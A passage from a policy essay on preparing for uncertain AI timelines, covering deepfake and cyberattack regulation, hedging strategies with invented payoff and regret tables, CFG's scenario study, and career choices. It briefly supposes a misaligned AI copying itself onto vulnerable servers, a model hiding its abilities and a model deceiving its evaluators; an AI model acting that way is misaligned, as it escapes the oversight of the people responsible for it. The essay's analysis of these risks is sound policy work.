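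Regulators also gain skills from ordinary cases. To apply the deepfake ban, they have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The preamble mentions filtering training data, training models to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Developers use many of the same methods to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and an inspector who has learned how users get around one safeguard will ask better questions about another. Sarma and colleagues want governments to build this kind of technical expertise and warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. But experience with image filters would not teach an inspector how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

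Incident reports can reveal failures that look minor but have wider causes. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Reuters still obtained such images from Grok after X and xAI had announced restrictions. This continued the abuse of the people pictured and also gave regulators evidence that a developer's statement about its safeguards can be wrong, which matters a great deal when the next statement concerns weapons or loss of control. The database relies on public reports, so it can miss incidents that journalists and researchers do not find. Mandatory reporting is meant to fill that gap, though after the Hugging Face break-in the EU still had trouble learning of incidents promptly.

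### Cyberattacks as a mundane and an extreme risk

Defences against cyberattacks, for example, can serve both purposes. In the autumn of 2026, criminals began to use AI agents on a much larger scale. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in such hacks since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI. In December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns were targeting critical infrastructure.

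A mundane harm, such as the theft of a customer database, may start with the same unpatched server as a potentially catastrophic attack that shuts down a country's power grid. A misaligned AI trying to copy itself to other computers could use that server too. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An official who gets hospitals to install updates and keep working backups therefore protects patients now and removes some of the easiest targets for a more dangerous attacker later.

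This fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps even if nobody knows which AI will attack, or when. It may not be enough against much more capable AI, which could find flaws that no update has fixed. The example also doesn't extend to every present-day rule. Better security protects against both criminals and runaway AI because both attack computers, but a rule on credit scoring has no comparable connection to an AI takeover.

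### How regulation can backfire

Some rules reassure people without protecting them. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images through X's own procedure, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When the researchers reported images as copyright violations, X took them down quickly. A regulator who checked only that a reporting procedure existed would have found nothing wrong. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible in mid-January, and that images X had removed remained available at their direct addresses. These cases count against rules that nobody tests, but the copyright result suggests that platforms act fast when they expect consequences.

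False reassurance could be more dangerous with frontier AI. If a government believes that a company's completed paperwork means its model is safe, it may relax when it should be asking for access. An evaluator who certifies a model she can't test could do more harm than one who refuses.

Compliance also takes a larger share of a small company's turnover. If meeting a rule costs €200,000, a company with a turnover of €2 million spends 10% of it, while one with a turnover of €100 billion spends 0.0002%. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union acknowledged that the high-risk rules had been more burdensome than expected, and that a duty to ensure that staff understand AI had been especially hard on smaller firms. It softened that duty and let smaller companies submit simpler documentation. If rules on present harms drive out small competitors, they will strengthen the few large companies whose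 power Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry about.

Legislators who spend years defending unpopular rules on minor uses of AI may also have little political support left when they need to restrict a dangerous model. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. It did not become law in that form, but it shows how a backlash could remove useful safety rules along with the ones that provoked it.

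Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the idea behind that bill, that countries must give up oversight to win an AI race. He argues that removing safeguards does lasting damage in exchange for a short-lived technical lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that oversight protects national security against disinformation and hacking now, and later against biological weapons and then AI that people cannot control. His case is strongest against scrapping regulation wholesale. It is less useful for choosing between rules, because he defends well-designed regulation, and much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law.

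A rule can obstruct people who are trying to prevent harm. A company may need data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring software discriminates, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment widened an exception that lets companies use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Someone testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may have to try to make it do so, and the amendment permits this only where national law recognises a defence for such work. Without that defence, a tester could break the law by looking for the failure it is meant to prevent. In cybersecurity, a model that refuses every question about breaking into computers also refuses questions from a hospital technician trying to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

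None of these problems affects all present-day regulation. They are reasons to prefer rules that officials can test, that fall mainly on companies able to cause serious harm, and that let defenders do their work. The deepfake ban does fairly well by these standards. Compliance depends on whether the safeguards work, and the ban still lets developers build image generators.

### Whether the two agendas compete

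People who work on present harms often complain that talk of human extinction distracts the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025), which reports three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

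In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simple claim that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, since the experiments measured reactions to headlines people had just read. The experiments also tested whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, whereas someone with short timelines fears that present harms will take up the effort needed to prepare for transformative AI.

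That fear is more about officials' time than about public concern. Voters can care about both deepfakes and an AI takeover, but an official who spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so assigning five of them to inspect image generators would take up about an eighth of its capacity. But if a public outcry over deepfakes persuaded legislators to pay for ten more inspectors, the unit could do that work and have five people to spare. Public attention may therefore help both causes, even though they compete for staff time.

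Parliament and the Council can negotiate only so many bills at once, so a separate law on deepfakes might have delayed something else for a year. But legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which they were already rushing to pass, so it probably took little extra time. A popular measure against present harms can also help a larger bill pass, so people who want regulatory powers over frontier models could benefit from including one in their bill. But the measure could also create enough new disputes to defeat the bill.

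Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* how the two camps could cooperate. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. For example, a children's charity and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could both support a rule that gives independent testers access to a model before its release, even if they disagree about which AI risk is worse. The charity wants to know whether the model makes abusive images, and the researcher wants to know whether it deceives its evaluators.

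Such an agreement works as long as the policy serves both purposes. Once the testers have access but can afford only one more specialist, someone has to choose between hiring an expert on image abuse and one on deceptive models, and the disagreement about priorities returns.

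## Hedging and robust policy

A manager who can afford only one more specialist has to choose whom to hire without knowing when transformative AI will arrive, and waiting to find out may take too long. Governments, funders and research communities face the same problem. People recommend at least four strategies to them, and often call all of them hedging.

### Four strategies

*Hedging* means accepting a worse outcome in the scenario one expects in order to do better in another. For example, a ministry that expects AI to arrive late hedges if it moves two lawyers from a long standards programme to work on an emergency procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market within days. If AI does arrive late, the standards come a little later and the procedure goes unused.

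*Diversification* means dividing resources among projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Unlike hedging, it doesn't require favouring one scenario. The European Commission would diversify by funding information requests to developers, work on a technical standard and talks about an international agreement. If advanced AI arrived early, the standard would be useless, but the requests would still be useful.

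A *robust option* does reasonably well in every scenario considered, though it may be the best in none. For a regulator, hiring technical staff is a good example, because an engineer who can test a frontier model is useful in a crisis next year and still useful in 2040 if she has kept her skills up to date. Robustness is a property of a single option, unlike diversification, which describes a set of options.

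*Keeping options open* means acting now to be able to choose later. Legislators could write a power to inspect data centres into law but leave it dormant until the Commission activates it. They would have to negotiate the power now, but the decision about whether to use it could wait. If they put off legislating, the Commission would have no such power to activate.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord extends his volcano example. If the volcano erupts within a year, the town won't have time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so it needs an evacuation plan. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. Ord wants the town to diversify by doing both.

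### A choice between three plans

Suppose a government can afford only one of three plans. It can prepare only for the early arrival of advanced AI, for instance by writing crisis plans, draft new consumer rules, which take years to apply, or build up a regulator's technical staff. The payoffs below are in invented units of good. The first forecast gives early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

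| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value, first forecast | Expected value, second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Draft new consumer rules | 0 | 5 | 9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Build technical staff | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

For example, the plan for early arrival is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6 on the first forecast. It is the best plan on that forecast, but it beats building staff by only 0.3 units. On the second forecast it is the worst, 2.1 units behind. A government that can't decide between the forecasts therefore has good reason to build staff.

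The case for building staff doesn't depend on a precise forecast. If the probability of middle arrival stays at 30%, building staff has the highest expected value whenever the probability of early arrival is between about 17% and 46%. Two ministers who put the probability of early arrival at 20% and 45% could therefore agree to build staff despite their different forecasts.

Another way to choose is by *regret*, which in decision theory is the payoff of the best plan in a scenario minus the payoff of the chosen plan.

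| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for early arrival | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Draft new consumer rules | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Build technical staff | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Building staff has the smallest maximum regret. This method needs no probabilities, so it appeals to people who distrust all the forecasts.

### What would overturn the result

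Hiring might be too slow. If technical staff do less than 3 units of good under early arrival, the maximum regret from hiring them rises above 7, and the plan for early arrival then has the lower maximum regret. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) notes that recruits from industry can wait 6 to 18 months for the security clearance that sensitive work requires. Governments can hire quickly, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it recruited people from OpenAI and DeepMind within months, but the EU's AI Office has mostly had to settle for more junior staff.

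The stakes might also be higher than those in the table. If all the payoffs under early arrival double, building staff has a regret of 8 in that scenario, and preparing only for early arrival has the smallest maximum regret. This would hold even if the probability of early arrival were one in a thousand, because maximum regret doesn't depend on probability. Expected value is a better guide here, and under the second forecast it would still favor building staff, by 7.5 to 6.2.

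Choosing the plan with the lowest maximum regret has a stranger defect. A proposal the government rejects can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme that does 14 units of good under early arrival and none otherwise. The government rejects it because its maximum regret is 9. But adding the programme to the list raises the maximum regret of building staff from 4 to 8, while that of preparing only for early arrival stays at 7. The government would therefore switch from building staff to preparing only for early arrival.

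Ord lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the common mistakes people make about timelines. He mainly means the feeling of regret. People dread spending years on a project that AI makes obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The regret in the table is a difference in payoffs, but the criticism still applies because this measure also leaves out how likely each outcome was. In this example, expected value is the better argument for building staff. The regret table is still useful for finding the scenario in which the plan falls furthest short, which here is early arrival. A cheap emergency procedure might cover part of that gap.

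Splitting the budget equally between preparing for early arrival and consumer rules could beat all three plans. If half the money does half the good, the mixture is worth about 5 units on either forecast, which is less than building staff. But if half the money does 70% of the good, because the first work on a problem often achieves the most, the mixture is worth 6.9 units on the first forecast and 7.1 on the second, more than any single plan. Whether a robust option is better than a mix of specialised ones therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls, which differs from one field to another.

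The same figures give an upper limit on the value of keeping options open. If the government could learn the date before choosing, it would always pick the best plan, for an expected 8.9 units on the first forecast and 8.6 on the second. On each forecast, that is 2.3 units more than the best plan chosen in advance, so a dormant power or reserve fund in this example is worth at most 2.3 units.

Simply waiting is usually worse than building staff at once. A government that does nothing until it can rule out early arrival gets no value if AI arrives early. Otherwise, it must choose one plan for both middle and late arrival, so the expected value of waiting is at most 3.3 on the first forecast and 6.0 on the second. Building staff at once is worth 6.3 on either. The comparison also assumes that the delay doesn't reduce the value of acting later, which is untrue of a law that takes three years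 to write.

### The asymmetry of costs

People who want to prepare for early arrival often say that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases in their review of AGI forecasting. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will be able to see who failed to act. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has apparently lost little, since it still has the experts and testing facilities it paid for.

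The argument against hedging is that the harms of too much preparation are harder to see than those of too little. Badly designed rules can hold back start-ups, open-source developers and defenders, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument for hedging can justify almost any precaution, because its supporters can always point to some catastrophe.

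Hidden costs can change whether preparation is worthwhile. Suppose being unprepared for early arrival costs 50 units, and preparing for an early arrival that doesn't happen costs 5. Preparation is then worthwhile if the probability of early arrival is above 5 ÷ (50 + 5), or 9%. If hidden costs raise the 5 to 20, the threshold rises to 29%. Informed people defend a range of probabilities that includes both figures, so the asymmetry doesn't settle whether to prepare without an estimate of what preparation costs.

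Some policies depend much more than others on when advanced AI arrives, so Sarma and colleagues sort them by that dependence. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination are worth having whenever it arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it doesn't.

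Robust policies tie the timing of each response to a different kind of evidence. Governments should base security rules on what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, and on the shorter plausible timelines. Help for workers can begin once job losses are measured, but governments have to set aside the money and build the training programmes beforehand.

Hedging requires someone to notice when the evidence changes. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they also advise against letting such triggers change policy automatically. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without much change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a threshold means as soon as AI reaches it. A regulator could follow both pieces of advice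 by holding a review when a trigger is met, without fixing the outcome in advance.

Many governments lack the people to carry out such a review. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for risks from frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively strong on institutions and organisation but weaker on technical evaluation and verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. These gaps support the high payoffs for technical staff in the invented table, because an extra engineer helps most where there are few.

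### Twenty options tested in five scenarios

CFG tried to find robust policies for Europe in a systematic way. It used five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** progress slows, and AI spreads widely.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete, at the expense of safety.
- **Diplomacy:** an incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards.
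- **Takeoff:** AI fully automates its own research and improves rapidly.

CFG started with a longlist of more than forty measures, mostly from its own earlier work. Seven staff members independently scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also stated their overall confidence in each measure, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular scenarios.

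CFG sorts the twenty into two levels of urgency rather than ranking them individually. Six are "very urgent": unified capital markets, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, faster permits for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on preventing misuse of AI models, and basic safety science. The other fourteen are "urgent", and two of those concern the rules discussed here.

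| Measure | Urgency | Political feasibility | Difficulty | Where CFG expects it to help most | In Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify and streamline EU digital rules | Urgent | Medium | Moderate | Big AI and Plateau | Moderate value |
| Promote the Code of Practice as a global baseline | Urgent | High | Low | Big AI and Diplomacy | A foundation that may need stricter additions |

CFG uses "streamlining" to mean clarifying vague requirements in the AI Act and the laws on data and platforms, merging overlapping duties, and concentrating enforcement on the highest risks. This supports doing near-term regulatory work differently, but not abandoning it. None of the twenty measures is a new consumer protection law, but that is little evidence about the value of such laws, because the longlist came mainly from research on Europe's strategic position in AI, which was unlikely to cover consumer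 law.

The urgency ratings are not entirely consistent, including on whether digital rules can wait. CFG's conclusion again says that six measures are very urgent, but the measures it then names include streamlining digital rules and strengthening Europe's position in semiconductors, and leave out hiring experts and preventing misuse.

The bigger weakness is that the evaluators were seven colleagues scoring many ideas their own organisation had already proposed. *The closing window for AI governance*, an earlier CFG piece, had called for much more technical expertise in government, and the evaluators then ranked hiring experts near the top. The recommendation may well be right, and Sarma and colleagues make a similar one. But people who work together and read the same material are likely to make the same mistakes. CFG acknowledges that the scores are partly subjective and should be read as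 indicative.

The results also depend on which scenarios CFG chose. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built the five scenarios by consulting experts and combining different assumptions about the main uncertainties into coherent futures. *The future of AI*, CFG's introduction to the scenarios, says that CFG chose them to be thought-provoking and diverse as well as plausible. That is sensible for starting a discussion but a problem for testing robustness, because a measure that does well in four of the five scenarios may still be a poor choice if the fifth is by far the most likely.

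A different set of scenarios could give different results. GO-Science, the British government's science office, published its own five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Both sets include a takeoff, but CFG's version emphasises dramatic material gains and the difficulty of keeping humans in control, while in GO-Science's, misaligned systems pose severe risks and developers neglect safety as they race. A measure that eases the burden on AI companies might look harmless in CFG's takeoff but reckless in GO-Science's. GO-Science also leaves policy interventions out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, by contrast, governments are already negotiating, so almost any measure that helps negotiators looks good.

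For the question of timelines, the most important gap is that the scenarios differ more in what happens than in when it happens. CFG rates a "CERN for AI", a large international research institution, as highly valuable in the Takeoff scenario, but it also writes that such capacity has to be in place already, because Europe cannot build it fast enough once progress becomes rapid. Ord sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if timelines are two years, though he thinks it could be the most important project of all if they are ten. A measure that would work for a takeoff in 2038 could therefore fail for one in 2028.

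A search for robust measures also tends to exclude hedges. CFG deliberately favoured measures that help in several scenarios, and warns that it may have missed important ones suited to a single scenario. For example, an emergency procedure for withdrawing a model might be invaluable in the Takeoff scenario but nearly worthless in Plateau. A government that relied only on a test like CFG's could end up without one.

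CFG warns governments against picking and choosing among the twenty measures, because "Partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results". But its method doesn't capture how the measures depend on each other. If a measure works only alongside several others, it is less robust than its score suggests, because governments rarely adopt a whole package. Hiring technical staff does well by this standard, because they can begin testing models before Europe reforms its capital markets.

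### Who already bets on early arrival

Whether a group should do more to prepare for early or late arrival depends on what its members are already doing. Ord suspects that people who already work on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. In his 2026 essay on timelines, he pointed to the many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. But he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything that people in the field are working on.

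Michael Dickens accepted Ord's case for broad timelines but disagreed about the current balance of work between short and long timelines. His earlier *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended, such as misuse, permanent mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment. The usual response to these problems is to propose research. In his reply to Ord, Dickens wrote that much of this research assumes long timelines, and that he had seen almost no reports on how to solve the problems if timelines are short. The best answer he knew of was to pause AI development.

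Dickens also thinks the field puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time. He sees a stronger case for delaying AI if timelines are short, because alignment research is then less likely to succeed before AI arrives.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because Ord is describing the field as a whole and Dickens is describing how it divides its work among problems. In a field of 100 researchers, for example, 80 might work on alignment and plan for AI before 2030, while 20 work on unemployment and plan for AI after 2035. A funder who sees a 40% chance of AI arriving before 2030 could fairly say that the field overweights early arrival, even though nobody in it is preparing for mass unemployment in 2029. If ten alignment researchers switched to planning for the late 2030s, that would address Ord's complaint but not Dickens's.

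Neither the funder nor the regulator has counted how much of its work assumes that the world will change slowly. The funder could do so by listing each grant's target problem, funding and expected date of first effect. The regulator could make the same list for its staff in an afternoon, and it might find that everyone who works on consumer protection is making that assumption.

Ord thinks governments are making a bigger mistake by neglecting the possibility that AI will arrive early than his colleagues are by being overconfident that it will. Wiblin, who interviewed him, finds it even stranger that some officials expect AI soon while their institutions carry on almost as if they didn't. The same forecast can therefore justify opposite actions. A foundation whose grants all assume AI will arrive by 2029 might fund a ten-year project, while a ministry that has never considered that date might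 write an emergency plan.

Ord would rather people specialise than all hedge in this way, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. That requires someone to track which periods nobody is covering, and a government or a large funder is better placed to do so than any of the specialists.

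## Choosing a career when timelines are uncertain

The sixth premise of the argument for neglect is that people who do near-term regulatory work could do more good elsewhere. A foundation can test this by comparing whole fields, but one person can only compare the jobs she might get, and she usually has to pick one. If she takes short timelines seriously, she often has to choose between doing urgent work now, with the skills she has, and spending years becoming much better at something.

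### A sprint or a slow investment

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a 2026 post by a first-year university student, compares two options. The first is to sprint, studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to AI safety research as soon as possible. The second is to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. If timelines are short, sprinting produces 5 units of impact and staying produces none, because the world changes before the slower preparation has an effect. If timelines are medium, sprinting produces 2 units and staying produces 50.

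If short and long timelines are equally likely, the sprint is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 units, and the slow investment is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. Even for someone who is 80% confident in short timelines, the slow investment is worth more, at 10 units compared with 4.4.

The rule for the Commission official's move, *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, applies here too. The sprint gains *G* = 5 − 0 = 5 if timelines are short and loses *L* = 50 − 2 = 48 if they are medium. Adding *p* × *L* to both sides and dividing by *G* + *L* gives the break-even point, so the sprint is better when

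*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With the student's numbers, the break-even point is 48 ÷ 53, or about 91%. The student thinks being that confident about anything this uncertain would be worrying in itself. But the student admits making up the payoffs, and modest changes to them move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Sprint if short | Sprint if medium | Slow if short | Slow if medium | Sprint is better above |
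|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 91% |
| Slow investment pays less | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 62% |
| Slow investment pays less, and the sprint pays more | 20 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 29% |
| Slow investment pays less, but does some good early | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 80% |

Timelines are short here if AI arrives before the slow investment pays off. If that takes five years, Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance of short timelines, and the forecast that puts half its probability before 2028 gives about 60%. Both are below 62%, so people who hold these very different forecasts should make the same choice with three of the four sets of payoffs. They should choose differently only with the fourth, where the break-even point is 29%. Someone in the student's position may therefore learn more by checking the payoffs than by following each new forecast.

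The 50 is probably too high for a first-year student. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd said that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The student's ratio of 50 to 2 falls within that range. But a student who graduates in 2030 won't have ten years' experience until 2040, and in Todd's medium scenario, AI automates AI research in the early 2030s.

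Most people who join a government also never become that influential. Suppose a student has a one in ten chance of reaching a position worth 100 units and otherwise ends up in one worth 4. The slow investment is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 units under medium timelines, and the break-even point falls from 91% to 70%.

The assumption people tend to make, that a long degree has zero impact until it is finished, is often wrong too. A doctoral student can publish, advise a parliamentary committee or organise other students before she finishes. As the last row of the table shows, a little early impact makes the slow investment compare much better with the alternatives.

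### How long to keep building skills

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, as they predict. In the second, bottlenecks delay this until the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, perhaps for decades. The longer the timeline, the more worthwhile it is to try different kinds of work and build *career capital*, the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that raise a person's later impact.

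Todd thinks younger people should generally plan for the medium scenario, because their ability to help is still growing fast. People with established careers can focus on the short scenario, because they have less to gain from further preparation. Averaging the arguments on both sides, he suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the short scenario. He places a person's best year for impact at the point where her rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI.

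A person should act once her ability no longer grows fast enough to make up for the delay. Suppose each year of waiting cuts the value of a given contribution by 20%, because AI may have arrived or more people may be working on the problem. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if her ability grows by more than 25%, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A student may double her ability in a year, which would justify waiting, but an official with twenty years' experience may add only 5%, so she should act now.

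In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview published in the same month, Todd gives a rule of thumb for retraining. If a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, she recoups it in four or five years, so he thinks it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too generous, because a year of training followed by four years at 120% productivity produces only 4.8 years' worth of work at her original rate, compared with 5 if she skips the training. She would need a 25% gain to break even.

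She needs a larger gain if AI might arrive during those five years, because she gives up the first year, which is the most likely to come before AI arrives. If she trains in 2027 and ignores everything after 2031, the break-even gain is about 28% on Ord's forecast and 42% on the forecast with half its probability before 2028. Todd says people can often raise their impact by much more than 20%, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. A lawyer who spends a year learning how developers test models might well gain more than 42%, but one who takes a second general law degree probably wouldn't.

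Todd's own career is slight evidence for starting early on work that takes a long time to produce results. In 2016, he published a call for people to work on AI but kept building the effective altruism community himself. He now almost wishes he had followed his own advice, because people who did are often in senior positions at research organisations and in governments. He would hear less, though, about people who moved into AI in 2016 and did not succeed.

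Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years, it stays the best about half the time, which also favours slow plans. But his guess relies on his broad forecast, so someone with shorter timelines should expect such options to stay the best less often.

*Policy career planning in the age of imminent...*, an essay from the summer of 2026, argues that conventional careers build up impact steadily, while a policy career in the next few years may depend on a few unpredictable openings. It therefore advises people to stay close to where openings appear, run many small experiments and reconsider their plans every few months. It says that a six-year doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane" on these assumptions. It also reports that many people have gone from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow policy question within twelve months.

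These fast risers show that a quick rise is possible, but not how often people try and fail. The essay's main comparison, the start of the Covid pandemic in March 2020, also supports both kinds of preparation. Some of the people who mattered most then had no special training but were well placed and reacted quickly. Others had spent years writing pandemic plans that suddenly became important. If everyone had only waited in a good position to react, nobody would have had a plan to offer.

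### Why one person need not copy the community's mix

In a 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt argued that effective altruists should take a portfolio approach to advanced AI, investing in strategies for several different scenarios. This advice applies to the community as a whole, so individual members need not divide their own time between preparing for, say, 2028 and 2040.

Suppose a year of an experienced lobbyist's work is worth 8 units if it is aimed at early AI and AI arrives early, or 3 if it is aimed at late AI and AI arrives late. For a student, the values are 1 and 6. Work aimed at the wrong scenario is worth nothing. If both divide their time equally between the scenarios, together they produce 4.5 units in either one. If the lobbyist works only on early arrival and the student only on late arrival, they produce 8 units if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. Specialising produces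 more in either case, even though each person has bet on a single scenario.

The advantage can be greater in practice, because people who divide their time often do less than half as much of each job. An evaluator who spends half the week on other things may fall behind on how companies train their models. She would also waste her former colleagues' time by making them explain it.

This reasoning depends on other people covering the other scenarios. If a ministry has only one AI adviser, she should spend some time on each scenario, even if that makes her less expert. The reasoning also fails if everyone assumes that someone else is covering the late scenarios. A person choosing a specialism should find out what her likely colleagues are doing, then consider where one more person with her skills would add most.

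### Reasons to hedge personally

A community with a hundred projects can tolerate the failure of one, but the person who gave up her salary to work on it may be unable to pay her rent. Because money matters more to someone who has little of it, she can reasonably accept a somewhat lower expected impact in return for a secure income. A secure income also protects her later impact, since someone who has used up her savings may have to take the first job she can find.

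Exhaustion is another risk. Suppose someone works 50% more than usual in 2027 and is then too burnt out to work in 2028. She does 1.5 years' work in two years, instead of the 2 she would have done at a normal pace. The sprint is better only if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that her work in 2028 will no longer matter. A rough average of the forecasts gives about a 25% chance of transformative AI arriving before 2028.

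A reader who works with highly analytical people at different stages of their careers thinks the student's post underrates personal fit. The student had argued that people can learn almost anything. The reader calls this a trap, because the people they had seen achieve the most were drawn to their field and had not chosen it by calculation. These are one person's observations, but they matter for the table, where a payoff of 50 after several years assumes that she keeps going that long.

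Some skills also keep their value better than others. 80,000 Hours' summary of the May interview lists work that is hard to automate fully, such as messy judgement and dealing with people, and work that makes AI more useful, such as reviewing the code it writes. It also includes producing things that society could use far more of. By these standards, a lawyer who can question a company's engineers is better placed than one who mainly summarises case law. Todd doesn't expect any skill to be safe permanently, so he recommends adapting to whatever is most valuable at the time.

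The last reason to hedge is that people can learn a lot before they commit. In three months, a person can find out whether she is good at testing models, though not when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose she sees a 40% chance of short timelines and a 60% chance of medium ones. Her slow plan is worth 0 if timelines are short and 10 if they are medium, so its expected value is 6. A sprint is worth 2 if timelines are medium. If they are short, it is worth 20 if the work suits her and 5 if it doesn't, which she thinks are equally likely.

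If the work suits her, the sprint has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2. If not, it is worth 3.2. Without knowing which is true, she would sprint, for an average of 6.2. If she could find out from a short trial, she would sprint only if the work suited her and otherwise follow the slow plan, for an average of (9.2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7.6. The trial is therefore worth doing as long as it lowers her expected value by less than 1.4 units.

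The route into AI work that Todd recommends resembles such a trial. He suggests taking a crash course in the main problems, talking to as many people in the field as possible, applying for jobs and fellowships, and doing a small project to show employers. He has seen many people change careers this way within months, though he warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another field, or contribute from their current job.

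### Four people and their real alternatives

The break-even formula can be applied to four people for whom the argument for neglect has quite different implications. The payoffs below are invented. "Early" means that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, which has a probability of 20% under Ord's forecast and 60% under the shorter forecast.

| Person | Move under consideration | Gain if AI is early | Loss if AI is late | Move above |
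|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-law enforcer | From platform cases to the AI Office | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Law student | From university to AI policy work, without a degree | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Machine-learning engineer | To an AI company's safety team instead of the AI Office | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Senior advocate | From consumer law to frontier AI | 18 | 4 | 18% |

On these numbers, the student should stay and the advocate should move under either forecast. The best choice for the enforcer and the engineer depends on which forecast they believe.

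#### The platform-law enforcer

A European Commission official who investigates large platforms under the Digital Services Act is wondering whether to resign. If she did, she would lose her legal powers and compete for advocacy jobs with people who have done them for years. A more realistic alternative is to move to the Commission's AI Office. In its July recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission estimated that it would have about 40 enforcement jobs to fill in 2027.

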